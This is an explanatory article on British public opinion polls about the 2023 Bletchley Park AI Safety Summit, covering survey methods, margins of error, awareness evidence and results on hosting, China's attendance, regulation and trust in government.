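# British Public Awareness of and Reactions to the 2023 Bletchley Park AI Safety Summit

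## The summit and how to read polls about it

The AI Safety Summit, held on 1 and 2 November 2023, was the first global summit on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). The British government, then under the Conservative Prime Minister Rishi Sunak, hosted it at Bletchley Park, the Buckinghamshire estate where British codebreakers worked on the Enigma cipher during the Second World War. Pollsters asked many questions about AI that autumn, but only a few were about the summit. Surveys can measure whether people noticed the summit, approved of it, trusted the government on AI or worried more afterwards, but the answer to one of these questions may not help answer the others.

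Ministers built the summit around "frontier AI". The UK Government's introduction to the event, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), defines this as highly capable general-purpose models that can do a wide variety of tasks and match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced models of the day. In late 2023 that meant the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and, above all, the models that would follow them. Ministers focused on two kinds of risk: misuse, for instance by someone planning a biological or cyber attack, and loss of control over systems that should follow human intentions. They left misinformation, bias and mass automation to other international forums and domestic policy.

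That choice led to the main dispute about the summit, over whether governments should focus on possible future catastrophes or on harms already under way, such as lost jobs and misinformation. In an open letter to Sunak, more than 100 organisations argued for focusing on existing harms, as Cantwell-Corn (2023) reported in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*. CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1* describes US Vice President Kamala Harris's speech in London on the first day of the summit as a diplomatic version of the same criticism.

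### June to November 2023

Sunak announced the summit on 7 June 2023, during a visit to Washington. The UK Government's press release, *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, gave no venue and no date beyond the autumn. The government announced both on 24 August in *Iconic Bletchley Park to host UK AI Safety Summit in early November*. People surveyed in July could at most have heard that a summit was planned.

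Through October the government ran preparatory events with the Alan Turing Institute, the British Academy, the trade body techUK and the Royal Society. It also held two question-and-answer sessions on social media, one with Sunak's representative Matt Clifford and one with the Technology Secretary, Michelle Donelan. Anyone could ask a question, though few people outside the field were likely to come across the sessions.

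On 26 October Sunak gave a speech at the Royal Society in London. He warned that AI could make chemical and biological weapons easier to build, and that in the most extreme and unlikely cases humanity could lose control of it altogether. But he said this was "not a risk that people need to be losing sleep over right now". He also said the UK's answer was "not to rush to regulate" (Sunak, 2023, *Prime Minister's speech on AI*), and asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something that nobody yet fully understood. He instead offered government expertise through a new AI Safety Institute, which would examine and test new models. The speech contained both a warning and a reassurance, so it is hard to say in advance which way it should have moved public worry, if at all.

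Labour, then in opposition, chose the summit's second day to announce a tougher position. It wanted companies to report to a regulator before training any model above a certain level of capability, as Hayward reported in *Voters don’t share Rishi Sunak’s easy-going approach to AI*. By then the two main parties differed over regulation, a topic covered in several of that autumn's polls.

The summit was small, with around 100 participants. They included Harris, the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, and, from industry, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk. *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off* (Gill, 2023) counts their attendance among Sunak's successes. UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023) found 40 industry bodies on the guest list, half of them with headquarters in the United States. China sent a delegation,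 over the objections of some in Sunak's own party. The public's only access was a livestream of the keynote speeches on 1 November.

Three things came out of the two days that matter for the polls.

Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union backed the Bletchley Declaration, published on 1 November. In the UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the governments acknowledge that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The declaration creates no binding rules, but the governments resolve to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and develop policies in response, while accepting that national approaches may differ.

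The testing agreement followed on 2 November among a narrower group of ten countries, the European Union and ten companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft. China was not part of it. It covered testing new models for dangerous capabilities before and after release, but the word "agreement" overstates the commitment. According to the UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the participants "recognised the importance" of working together, and governments would "plan", depending on their circumstances, to invest in testing. Poll respondents who said governments should test AI models were therefore often asking for something firmer than the summit had delivered.

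Britain also launched the AI Safety Institute (renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025), which Sunak had announced the week before. Its first job was to prepare a testing process for the models due in 2024. In his closing statement, *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) added two further results: a report on the state of the science, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and a series of later summits, with South Korea and France as the next hosts.

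That evening, back in London, Sunak interviewed Musk on stage at Lancaster House. Musk predicted that "there will come a point where no job is needed", and Sunak replied that he thought work gave people meaning. They also discussed regulation and China, whose presence at the summit Musk called "essential" (Henshall, 2023, *Elon Musk Tells Rishi Sunak AI Will Eliminate the Need for Jobs*). The conversation did not go out live. City A.M.'s *X owner Elon Musk tells PM Rishi Sunak AI will eventually mean ‘no job is needed’* gave 9pm as the time it would appear on X, Musk's social media platform. The interview was formally separate from the summit, but people who heard about "the AI summit" on the news may well have had Musk in mind. A poll conducted before that night cannot include reactions to the interview.

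### How to read a poll

A poll's fieldwork dates, the days on which the pollster collected answers, matter far more here than its publication date. The Office for National Statistics (2023), Britain's official statistics agency, released a large survey on AI on 30 October, two days before the summit, and mentioned the summit in its introduction. But its interviewing had ended on 1 October, so the events of the summit week could not have affected the answers. The polling company YouGov dates one of its surveys to 26 October, the day of Sunak's speech, so some people may have answered before he spoke, and few can have had long to think about what he said. PoliticsHome, a political news site, published a poll in the week of the summit, but the publication date alone does not show whether respondents had seen any coverage of the event when they answered.

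Some of these samples cover the United Kingdom, and others cover only Great Britain, which leaves out Northern Ireland. The British Polling Council's *FAQs About Polling* explains that pollsters often exclude Northern Ireland because its party system is different. The exclusion hardly matters here because Northern Ireland has about 3% of the UK's population. Even if opinion there differed by 20 points, the national figure would shift by less than one point.

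Poll results depend partly on how the pollster found its respondents. Most British polls now use opt-in online panels, made up of people who signed up to take surveys and gave details about themselves when they joined. The company uses those details to pick a sample that resembles the population. But people who volunteer for online surveys are probably more comfortable with technology than people who never would, and this self-selection could bias answers about AI more than answers about, say, pensions. A random-probability panel instead recruits from a list of addresses. *Public attitudes to AI* (2023), by Ipsos, used a panel of this kind with over 25,000 members. Every UK household has a known chance of being invited, and Ipsos gives tablets and free data to people who are offline. People can still decline, so this method reduces self-selection but doesn't eliminate it.

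Either kind of sample comes out somewhat lopsided, and pollsters correct this by weighting. If young men make up 12% of the population but only 6% of the sample, each young man's answers count double. The Office for National Statistics first adjusted for people who had not responded or had dropped out, then matched its sample to the population by age, sex, region, housing tenure, qualifications and employment. Weighting can correct only for traits that pollsters have measured. If people interested in AI are more likely to complete a survey about it, in every age group and region, weighting by age and region will not correct for it.

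The margin of error is the range around a figure that chance in sampling alone could produce, usually stated at 95% confidence. For a simple random sample it is

$$\text{margin of error} = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where $p$ is the share of people who gave an answer, written as a fraction, and $n$ is the number of respondents. The 1.96 comes from the normal curve, 95% of which lies within 1.96 standard deviations of the middle. Take a sample of 1,000 in which 50% approve of something:

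$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times 0.5}{1000}}\approx 0.031$$

That is about 3 points either way, or a range of 47% to 53%. The British Polling Council's *A Quick Guide for Journalists* (2022) gives the same range. Because $n$ is under a square root, halving the margin requires four times as many respondents.

The formula assumes a pure random sample and ignores survey design and weighting, as Anthony Wells of YouGov notes in *How not to report opinion polls*. For most polls it is therefore a rule of thumb, and it probably understates the error. When two polls are compared to see whether opinion changed, both carry their own error. The margin on the difference between two polls of 1,000 is about 4.4 points where opinion is evenly split, so a rise in worry from 30% before the summit to 33% after it would be weak evidence of a real change, even if both polls had used identical wording.

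Polls about the summit are most likely to mislead through their wording. Most of the questions were prompted, meaning they named the subject or listed the possible answers. A person who had never heard of the summit could still tell a pollster that it was important for Britain to host it. That answer may be sincere, but it responds to a description the pollster has just supplied. It measures neither awareness (whether the person had already heard of the summit) nor salience (how readily the issue comes to mind, and how it ranks against the cost of living or the health service).

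Acquiescence bias, people's tendency to agree with a statement or approve of a proposal because someone has put it to them, makes this worse. The British Polling Council advises pollsters to ask "Do you agree or disagree that…?" rather than "Do you agree that…?", which implies a right answer. Balanced wording only partly solves the problem. A safety test, a watchdog and a summit on safety all sound sensible and require nothing of respondents, so a large majority for any of them is unsurprising.

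Poll answers also depend on what respondents understand "AI" to mean. The Office for National Statistics gave its respondents a definition that included product recommendations, facial recognition, self-driving vehicles and chatbots. This is much broader than the frontier models on the agenda at Bletchley Park, so a complaint about a bank's chatbot doesn't show what the respondent thinks about losing control of AI.

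The share of "don't know" answers also matters, especially on a subject as unfamiliar as this one. If 30% of a sample has no opinion and 60% of the rest support a policy, 42% of the whole sample supports it, and a headline saying that a majority backs it is wrong.

It also matters who paid for a poll. The British Polling Council warns that pressure groups often commission polls hoping to show that the public is on their side, and that even fair questions may cover only one aspect of an issue. ControlAI, which campaigns for stricter rules on AI, commissioned YouGov and published the results a week before the summit under the title *Poll Reveals British Voters Overwhelmingly Favour Regulation* (2023). The government also had an interest. While it was preparing to host the summit, its Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation paid the company Deltapoll for the nine-country study *International survey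 of public opinion on AI safety*. A competent pollster will report the answers honestly for any client, and the client influences a poll mainly by choosing what to ask. Under the British Polling Council's *Overview Of The Rules Of Disclosure*, member companies must name the client and give the dates, method and sample size so that readers can judge for themselves.

A few surveys repeat similar questions, which makes them more useful for detecting change. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation ran a tracker whose third wave, the *Public Attitudes to Data and AI (PADAI) Tracker Survey*, preceded the summit. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published the fourth wave, *Public attitudes to data and AI* (2024), more than a year after the summit. Ipsos surveyed its panel again in March 2024 and reported on both rounds in *People are uncomfortable with AI replacing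 human judgement for high-stakes decisions*.

| Pollster | Commissioner | Fieldwork | Sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office for National Statistics | Own survey | 26 July–1 October 2023 | 12,511 adults, Great Britain |
| Savanta | Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation | 11–23 August 2023 | 4,225 adults, UK |
| Ipsos | None named | 14–20 September 2023 | 5,098 adults, UK |
| YouGov | ControlAI | 18–19 October 2023 | British voters |
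| Deltapoll | Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation | Before the summit | General public, nine countries |
| YouGov (2023) | None named | 26 October 2023 | 2,805 adults, Great Britain |
| Savanta | PoliticsHome | Published in summit week | 2,060 people, UK |
| Survation | Luminate | Cited by Hayward on 2 November 2023 | Size not given by Hayward |
| Ipsos | None named | 21–27 March 2024 | 5,150 adults, UK |

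## How many people noticed the summit

No pollster appears to have published a figure for how many Britons had heard of the summit, including YouGov, Ipsos, Opinium and More in Common. The remaining evidence is indirect, mostly about the problems and news stories people had in mind. It suggests that the summit made little impression on most people, but it is consistent with either 20% or 60% of Britons having heard of it.

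Some published figures are easy to mistake for measures of awareness of the summit. DSIT reported that 95% of UK adults had heard of AI, but its online interviews ended the day before the government announced the venue and date. In both September 2023 and March 2024, about a quarter of adults said they knew at least a fair amount about AI, according to Ipsos' *Public Trust in AI* (2024), but this figure also concerns the technology rather than the summit. PoliticsHome's *Public Supports AI Safety Summit* reported that 76% thought it important for Britain to host the summit, but this was a prompted question, which people could answer without having heard of the summit before.

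### What a usable question would have looked like

A pollster could have asked people whether, before taking the survey, they had seen, read or heard anything about an international meeting on AI safety in Britain. The question would have needed a "not sure" option, and it would have had to come before any other question on AI so that earlier questions didn't remind people of the summit. The best time to ask was the week or so after 2 November.

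A yes-or-no question would still have overstated awareness, because people say they have heard of things they can't describe. In the August 2023 wave of the government's own tracker, 48% of respondents said they had come across a news story about the use of data in the previous six months. When asked to describe it, 36% of them could not remember what it was about, leaving about 31% of the whole sample who could. In the summer 2024 wave, DSIT found that 44% recalled a story but 52% of those people could not say what it was, leaving about 21%. A question asked a week after the summit would have been less affected by forgetting than one covering six months, but it would still have needed a follow-up asking people to describe what they had heard.

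Another safeguard is to ask part of the sample about a made-up event. If 40% said they had heard of the Bletchley summit and 15% of a comparable group said they had heard of the made-up one, the true figure for Bletchley would be closer to 25% or 30% than to 40%.

Between 18 and 29 October, shortly before the summit, the Office for National Statistics (ONS, 2023) asked adults in Great Britain whether they had heard of government schemes to help with energy bills, such as the Energy Price Guarantee and the Warm Home Discount. 36% had not heard of any of the schemes listed. If over a third of adults were unaware of schemes that affected their own bills, it would be surprising if nearly everyone had heard of a two-day meeting of politicians and technology executives. This is only an analogy, and Elon Musk's attendance may have drawn extra attention to the summit.

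### Whether AI appeared among the country's important issues

Without a direct question about the summit, the next best evidence comes from polls that asked people about the country's problems. These polls measure how important people think an issue is. A jump in mentions of AI in November would have been good evidence that people had noticed something, but the lack of a jump is much weaker evidence that they hadn't, since a person could watch a long report from Bletchley Park and still think the health service mattered more.

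ONS runs a regular survey of this kind, and three waves took place around the time of the summit. ONS asks people, "What do you think are important issues facing the UK today?" (wording published later, in ONS, 2025), and they choose as many answers as they like from a list in random order. Around 2,400 people answered each time, drawn from those who had completed earlier official surveys.

In the survey wave of 18 to 29 October, just before the summit, 89% chose the cost of living, 84% the NHS, 72% the economy, 59% climate change and the environment, 58% housing, and 49% international conflict.

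The next wave ran from 1 to 12 November, starting on the summit's first day. This timing should have made it the most useful of the three, but the ONS (2023) bulletin did not report the shares for each issue. It did report on whether people could recognise when they were using AI and whether they expected it to benefit them, but none of the published findings concerned the summit. Since 2,370 people were already answering questions about AI, one more question could have measured how many had noticed the summit.

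In the ONS (2023) figures for 15 to 26 November, the cost of living was still at 89%, the NHS at 87% and the economy at 74%. Climate change followed at 61%, then crime (60%), housing (59%), immigration (54%) and international conflict (50%). Most figures had moved by one or two points since October, which is about what chance alone would produce in samples of this size.

None of the three bulletins mentions AI or technology as an issue. But they report only the leading answers and leave the full list to separate datasets, so AI may have been an option that few people chose, or it may not have been an option at all. If it wasn't, the results could not have reflected public interest in the summit, however widespread. YouGov's question has the same weakness, because its survey of 11 to 13 November asked people to tick up to three issues from a list (YouGov, 2023).

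ONS still covers AI mainly through separate questions. The issues that ONS (2026) named for June 2026 ranged from the cost of living (88%) to housing (52%), and again did not include AI. The share of people choosing employment had risen from 31% in June 2024 to 54%. Some of them may well have had AI in mind, but ONS does not ask for their reasons.

Ipsos' monthly Issues Index is a better test because people answer in their own words instead of choosing from a list. Interviewers telephone about 1,000 adults in Great Britain and ask for the most important issue facing the country, then for other important issues. Ipsos then sorts the answers into categories. The November interviews ran from 8 to 14 November, starting six days after the summit closed. Ipsos' *The economy remains the most mentioned important issue facing Britain* (2023) gives the results, and Ipsos' *Issues Index November 2023*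 (2023) contains the detailed tables. The table below compares them with the October and December results, from Ipsos' *Issues Index October 2023* (2023) and Ipsos' *Issues Index December 2023* (2023).

| Share mentioning each issue, unprompted | 4–11 October | 8–14 November | 8–13 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | 38% | 35% | 31% |
| Inflation and prices | 35% | 25% | 34% |
| NHS and healthcare | 31% | 24% | 28% |
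| Immigration | 22% | 22% | 29% |
| Housing | 16% | 18% | 15% |
| Defence, foreign affairs, terrorism | 5% | 11% | 7% |
| Unemployment | 6% | 5% | 6% |
| Other | 11% | 10% | 9% |
| Don't know | 12% | 16% | 15% |

Ipsos had no category for AI or technology in any of the three months. It had categories for the monarchy and Northern Ireland, though fewer than 1% of people mentioned each in November. These categories seem to be carried over from month to month, so the lack of one for AI doesn't show that nobody mentioned it.

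The table does put a ceiling on how many people mentioned AI. Ipsos would most likely have classed an answer such as "artificial intelligence" as "Other", and 10% of people gave an answer in that category. The share mentioning AI must have been lower, probably much lower, since "Other" also covered every other subject without its own category. When Ipsos asked for the single most important issue, only 3% gave an answer classed as "Other". Some people worried about AI taking jobs might have been counted under unemployment instead, but mentions of unemployment didn't rise in November either.

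"Other" fell by a point between October and November, well within the margin of error for the difference, which is a little under 3 points. If the summit had raised the share mentioning AI from, say, 1% to 2%, this survey could not have detected it. A rise to 6% or 7% would probably have shown up, unless mentions of other unusual subjects happened to fall at the same time.

### The war in Gaza and the coverage of the summit

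The same surveys did pick up Hamas's attack on Israel on 7 October 2023 and the war in Gaza that followed, which was still under way when delegates arrived at Bletchley Park. In the ONS survey, the share choosing international conflict rose from 38% in the wave of 4 to 15 October to 49% in the next one. In the Ipsos survey, mentions of defence and foreign affairs doubled from 5% to 11% between October and November, which Ipsos attributed to international events. Both of the earlier waves had begun before the attack, so these figures may understate the change. A big enough news story could clearly change the answers that autumn, even with the cost of living and the NHS among people's concerns, but the surveys show no comparable change for AI.

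The war also came up in news about the summit itself. PoliticsHome, citing The Times, reported tension within government over whether to invite Israel. Foreign Office officials reportedly thought that a video appearance by its prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, would distract from the summit's aims.

Accounts of the summit's media coverage differ. In the week of the event, YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic* described the media as "once again replete with warnings" about threats to the future of humanity. A week later, Matthew Gill of the Institute for Government, a think tank, wrote instead that driverless cars and possible cures for cancer had dominated prime-time news. He considered this a clear win for Sunak, who had warned beforehand about a loss of trust in the technology.

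Both could be right, because YouGov was describing front pages as the summit began, while Gill was looking back on the evening bulletins. Neither gave a count of stories, so these are only impressions. They still matter for any claim about the summit's effect on public worry, because a person who saw only coverage of cancer cures had little reason to become more worried.

Gill also thought the summit was unlikely to be "much noticed by the electorate". This is the most direct statement on awareness from an informed observer at the time, but it is a judgement, and he cited no poll or audience figures to support it. He was also writing about whether voters would notice a political success for Sunak, which is harder than knowing that a meeting took place. Gill thought the prime minister's interview with Musk would look strange to people outside the technology world. Someone might have seen it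 without learning what the governments had agreed or giving Sunak any credit for the agreement.

His judgement is probably right in that narrower sense. It fits the Ipsos results, but they cannot confirm it because they show only what people considered important.

### YouGov's tracker of noticed stories

YouGov now has a survey much closer to what the question requires, but it started in June 2024, seven months after the summit. This tracker asks people which one news story they have heard most about in the past few days. They answer in their own words, and an AI language model sorts the answers into categories.

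The first results included a story about Sunak, who had left the D-Day commemorations in France early to record an election interview. On 7 and 8 June, 11% of Britons named this as the story they had heard most about. Three days later the figure was 26%, according to YouGov's *Rishi Sunak’s D-Day blunder and the death of TV doctor Michael Mosley*. Another 9% soon named his remark that he had gone without Sky TV as a child. No comparable figure exists for the Bletchley summit.

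At the end of 2025, YouGov (2025) compiled a year of the tracker's roughly weekly surveys. The Budget came top, with 64% naming it at its peak, followed by the strikes on Iran (63%) and the Los Angeles wildfires (62%). Immigration to the UK came tenth, at 40%. YouGov's write-up mentions no AI story, although it discusses some stories that peaked at only 9% or 10%. That year included the AI summit in Paris, one of the successors to Bletchley. The write-up does mention Musk, for his interventions in British politics (13%) and his falling-out with Donald Trump (29%).

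The only wave available for 2026 is from 6 and 7 September. YouGov's summary highlighted natural disasters in Nepal (16%), a row over the funding of the political party Reform UK (14%) and immigration (6%). AI was not among the three stories, but the summary could easily have left out a story that 5% of people named. A single week is also weak evidence about the rest of the year.

People may notice AI news without naming it in YouGov's tracker, because each person can name only one story. YouGov warns that several big stories in the same week split the vote. If the tracker had been running in November 2023, someone who had followed the summit closely but heard even more about Gaza would have answered "Gaza". The tracker would have shown whether the summit was the biggest story of the week for many people, but finding out how many had heard of it at all would have required a separate question.

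## Savanta's poll on hosting the summit

Savanta appears to be the only polling company that asked the British public about the summit itself. It surveyed 2,060 people across the UK for PoliticsHome, which published the results in the week of the event. The article mentions the guest list that the government released on Tuesday 31 October and describes Sunak's interview with Musk, held two days later, as upcoming. Respondents were therefore commenting on a planned summit, almost certainly before the governments published the Bletchley Declaration.

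PoliticsHome gave neither the fieldwork dates nor the exact wording of the questions. Two other Savanta polls from those weeks show its usual method. *Westminster Voting Intention* (2023) surveyed 2,043 UK adults online between 27 and 29 October. *Cost of Living Poll* (2023), also commissioned by PoliticsHome, surveyed 2,278 between 3 and 5 November. Savanta weighted both samples by age, sex, region and social grade.

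If Savanta weighted the AI poll the same way, it did not adjust for education. Ipsos found that graduates were more likely to say they knew about AI, and that the groups who knew more tended to trust it more. A sample with too many graduates would therefore probably have been more favourable to AI than the public was.

### What "important to host" measures

In Savanta's poll, 76% of respondents said it was important for the UK to host the summit and 15% said it was not. The other 9% presumably had no opinion. The margin of error on the 76% is about 2 points.

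Questions like this usually offer degrees of importance, such as "very" and "fairly", but PoliticsHome reported only a combined figure, which doesn't show how strongly people felt. Hosting the summit would have mattered to a lot of people if 50% had said "very important" and 26% "fairly important", but most of the support would have been mild if the split had been 15% and 61%.

Respondents could also answer without having heard of the summit or knowing much about AI. Only 26% said they knew what AI was and could confidently explain it to someone else. Another 65% said they knew what it was but couldn't confidently describe it. Since 76% called hosting important and 74% didn't claim they could confidently explain AI, at least 50% of the sample must be in both groups. Their view is reasonable, because people can want talks on aviation safety without knowing how a jet engine works.

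Respondents could also call the summit important without approving of it. A campaigner who signed the open letter to Sunak could have thought the summit very important and objected to its guest list for that reason. In the same poll, 55% said large technology companies had too much influence over AI policy. By the same arithmetic as before, at least 31% of respondents must have held that view and also called hosting important. Someone else might have approved of the talks but answered "not important" because they saw no need for Britain to host them.

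PoliticsHome's headline, which began "Public Supports AI Safety Summit", was therefore somewhat stronger than Savanta's question justified. To measure approval, Savanta could have asked whether the government was right or wrong to hold the summit or, afterwards, whether it had gone well or badly. A harder question would have been whether the summit was a good use of the prime minister's time, given his other responsibilities.

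Still, a September 2023 Ipsos poll gives some reason to think the support was genuine. Ipsos asked whether various bodies were doing too much, too little or the right amount to regulate AI. For international governments working together, 64% said too little, 9% the right amount and 3% too much, while 24% didn't know. People could easily have said that governments were doing the right amount, but few did, so there was a good deal of demand for international action about six weeks before the summit. Some of the people who wanted more action may have been disappointed by a declaration without binding rules.

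### China and the other guests

Savanta asked how important it was for the United States, Japan, Germany, France, China, India and Brazil to attend the summit. The United States ranked highest, with 78% calling its attendance important. For China, 73% said attendance was important and 14% said it was not, while 63% said it was important for Brazil to attend.

Nearly two-thirds of respondents called Brazil's attendance important, though few people in Britain can have had a considered view of its part in AI safety. Many were probably applying a general principle that big countries should attend, or just found it easier to say yes. The 10-point gap between China and Brazil is therefore better evidence of a specific view about China than China's 73% is.

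Some MPs in Sunak's own Conservative Party had objected to China's invitation, accusing the government of "failing to think long term" about the threats China posed. Only 14% of respondents called China's attendance unimportant, so the MPs don't seem to have had much public support.

But a person could agree with the MPs that China was a threat and want it at the summit for that reason. Support might also have been lower if Savanta had set out the MPs' objections before asking. PoliticsHome did not report the China results by party, so it is unclear whether Conservative voters sided with the MPs.

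Discussion of the issue has continued since the Bletchley summit. Krasodomski (2026) argued in *How the UK should push for safer AI* that Britain could use its presidency of the G20 group of major economies to lead on preventing loss of control over AI. He thought Britain would need the support of both the United States and China.

### Risks, opportunities and who has influence

Savanta asked whether the government should focus more on the opportunities of AI or on its risks. Equal focus was the most common answer, at 46%, while 25% chose opportunities and 18% chose risks. The summit was mainly about risks, but PoliticsHome described the question as being about the government's approach to AI in general, so the answers are only indirect evidence of what people wanted from the summit.

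A middle option like "equally on both" also attracts people without a firm view. Of those who chose a side, 58% chose opportunities. The 7-point gap in the whole sample is larger than chance alone would likely produce.

More of Savanta's respondents expected AI to have a positive impact on UK society and the economy (39%) than a negative one (24%). Positive expectations were more common among men (45%) than women (32%), and among people aged 18 to 34 (50%) than those aged 55 and over (26%). They were also more common in London (52%) than in Wales (30%), though a UK sample of this size would include only about 100 people from Wales. People who voted Conservative in 2019 were as likely as Labour voters to see AI as positive, and as likely to see it as negative, so the parties' disagreement over regulation had apparently not divided their voters on the technology itself.

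An Ipsos poll in September had found the public much more pessimistic about AI. For UK society, 19% saw AI as more of an opportunity, 39% as more of a risk and 35% as both equally. For the economy, 23% saw it as more of an opportunity and 32% as more of a risk.

The difference in wording may explain part of this. A risk may never materialise, so a person could call AI a risk and still expect it to do more good than harm. Ipsos also used its random-probability panel, while Savanta probably relied on online volunteers. The Ipsos poll is therefore a more reliable measure of the general mood, and Savanta's small lead for opportunities over risks might well have disappeared in a sample like Ipsos's.

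The government's white paper on AI, published earlier in 2023, gave six examples of what AI could harm: human rights, personal safety, fairness, privacy and agency, societal wellbeing, and national security. Savanta also asked which of these was most important for Britain to raise with other countries at the summit, and 31% chose national security, nearly twice the share it would have had in an even split.

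Ipsos' September results are consistent with this. Of those polled, 52% saw AI as more of a risk than an opportunity for national security, a higher share than for the economy, society or themselves personally.

This preference fits reasonably well with ministers' concern about biological and cyber attacks. Loss of control of AI systems, the other half of their agenda, was not among the six examples or among the harms that PoliticsHome reported from a separate question about people's concerns. In that question, 73% were concerned about crime and online safety and 70% about employment prospects. Ministers had left mass automation to other forums, so the summit's agenda largely left out a worry that most of the public shared. It is unknown whether people would have ranked loss of control above or below employment prospects.

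Savanta also asked whether different groups had too much or too little influence over AI policy. The last column of the table is 100% minus the two published figures, so it combines people who thought the level was about right with people who didn't know.

| Influence over AI policy | Too much | Not enough | Neither answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large technology companies | 55% | 8% | 37% |
| UK government | 31% | 23% | 46% |
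| Charities and civil society organisations | 19% | 26% | 55% |

Campaigners had complained that large technology companies dominated the summit and that other voices were missing. The guest list was fairly even by number of organisations, with 40 from industry and 46 from universities and civil society, but these counts give little indication of who was listened to. A majority of the public shared the campaigners' suspicion of the companies. Far fewer people, 26%, thought charities and civil society had too little influence.

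The answers about the government are harder to interpret. More people thought it had too much influence than too little, yet in a September Ipsos poll 60% said it was doing too little to regulate AI. Making policy is a government's job, so "too much influence" may have been a way of expressing distrust. Respondents also gave more negative than positive answers to Savanta's two questions on trust in the government.

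### Whether Britons want the UK to lead

Britain still wanted to lead on AI safety after Sunak left office. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, wrote that the government wanted to lead the world in regulating AI but was divided over how strict the rules should be and which risks they should cover. If the 76% in Savanta's poll reflected a broader wish for Britain to take that role, other surveys should show it too.

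Ipsos reported a figure close to Savanta's. Its September 2024 report on trust in AI said that 7 in 10 people believed the UK should take a leading role on AI safety, but gave neither the exact question nor the date it was asked. People may have answered it in either the September 2023 or the March 2024 survey, so either before the summit or almost five months after it. The charts Ipsos published from the first survey do not include the question, which makes the later date slightly more likely. Ipsos' *Navigating the AI Transition* (2025) repeated the finding without a number.

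Ipsos also found that 58% were sceptical that countries could work together effectively on AI safety. Evidently, many people wanted Britain to lead the effort even though they doubted it would succeed.

Leading on safety sounds attractive when people aren't told about the possible downsides. The research company Public First told respondents about one in a 2024 survey carried out with the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. ITIF's *Brits More Optimistic Than Not About AI* (2024) gives the sample as over 2,000 UK adults, who answered before Sunak called the general election in May 2024.

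*What does the public think about AI?* (Dupont, Baron and colleagues, 2024) describes a Public First poll that made people choose between two positions. One was that the UK should stay at the technological frontier and develop AI rapidly, to have the most powerful systems in the world. The other was that it should develop AI responsibly, even if that meant slowing down and letting countries like China take the lead. The first position was chosen by 39% and the second by 43%, while 18% didn't know. With about 2,000 respondents, chance alone could produce a gap of about 4 points, so the result is close to a tie. The disagreement cut across demographic groups and parties.

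This is consistent with the Ipsos finding, because Ipsos reported on leadership in dealing with the risks, whereas Public First's first option was leadership in building the technology. Sunak wanted both kinds of leadership. He hosted a safety summit and said he would not rush to regulate, and neither of Public First's options describes that combination.

The wording of the second option also combined acting "responsibly", which hardly anyone opposes, with China taking the lead, which few people in Britain are likely to want. A person who rejected the option may have cared about safety and disliked only the part about China. The 43% could therefore be too high or too low as a measure of how many people would accept slower progress for the sake of safety.

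In their own words, supporters of the frontier mostly cited the danger of falling behind economically or militarily. Supporters of responsible development gave more varied reasons. Some expected haste to cause mistakes, and others wanted time to understand the risks and regulate them. One 55-year-old woman thought the country had "more important issues at the moment", which doesn't suggest support for leadership of any kind.

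*UK Compass*, a more recent survey of 2,774 UK adults, tested six other trade-offs, including ones on independent oversight, child safety and access to NHS data. People preferred safety to economic opportunity in all six. This suggests that they will give up some economic benefit for safety, but the questions were mostly domestic, so the results don't show whether people would let another country pull ahead.

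Ipsos (2025) found that 47% wanted the government to prioritise AI infrastructure owned and run within the UK, even if it took more time and money, while 32% preferred that it help people and businesses use the leading tools from around the world. In the same tracker, three in five wanted a more cautious approach to adopting AI, so the public can evidently support both national ambition and caution.

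People can also want Britain to lead in AI without expecting it to. In Ipsos' *Britons Divided on AI's Impact as UK Government Aims for Global Leadership*, only 15% thought the UK was likely to become the world leader in AI, and 48% thought it unlikely. Even becoming one of the world's leaders seemed likely to only 22% and unlikely to 37%.

The closest later comparison with Savanta's poll on summits comes from Public First. Dupont and colleagues reported that 61% favoured regular global conferences where governments and technology companies would monitor the progress of AI. In another 2024 result, 68% favoured an intergovernmental organisation to monitor AI safety, which suggests that people liked the idea of a permanent body at least as much.

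Public First let respondents say that a policy was unnecessary now but might be needed later, so its 61% is a somewhat stricter measure than Savanta's 76%. Nearly every policy on Public First's list was popular, though. A ban on new AI research was the only one that more people called a bad idea than wanted immediately.

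## YouGov's survey and trust in the Sunak government

On 26 October 2023, the day of Sunak's Royal Society speech, YouGov asked 2,805 British adults how much confidence they had in the ability of "current and future UK governments" to regulate AI effectively. *How much confidence do you have, if any* (2023) found very little confidence.

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| A great deal of confidence | 2% |
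| A fair amount | 11% |
| Not very much | 43% |
| None at all | 30% |
| Don't know | 14% |

The table uses the usual labels for this kind of question, matched to YouGov's figures in order. They fit YouGov's write-up, which put the share with confidence at 14%. The top two figures add up to 13% because YouGov rounded each one. If the labels are right, 73% had little or no confidence, with a margin of error under 2 points.

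Party made little difference, with 17% of Conservative voters and 13% of Labour voters confident. Views of the government in general were much more partisan. In a survey of 28 to 30 October by YouGov (2023), 29% of 2019 Conservative voters approved of the government's record, compared with 5% of Labour voters. People answering the AI question were probably not just judging Sunak's government, because Labour voters should then have been much less confident than Conservatives. If they had been picturing a future government under the Labour leader, Keir Starmer, Labour voters should have been more confident.

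Technology companies scored slightly higher than governments, with 18% of respondents thinking that the firms developing AI would do so responsibly. But YouGov asked whether companies would behave responsibly and whether governments would be able to regulate effectively, so a respondent could think that ministers meant well and still doubt that they could keep up with the technology.

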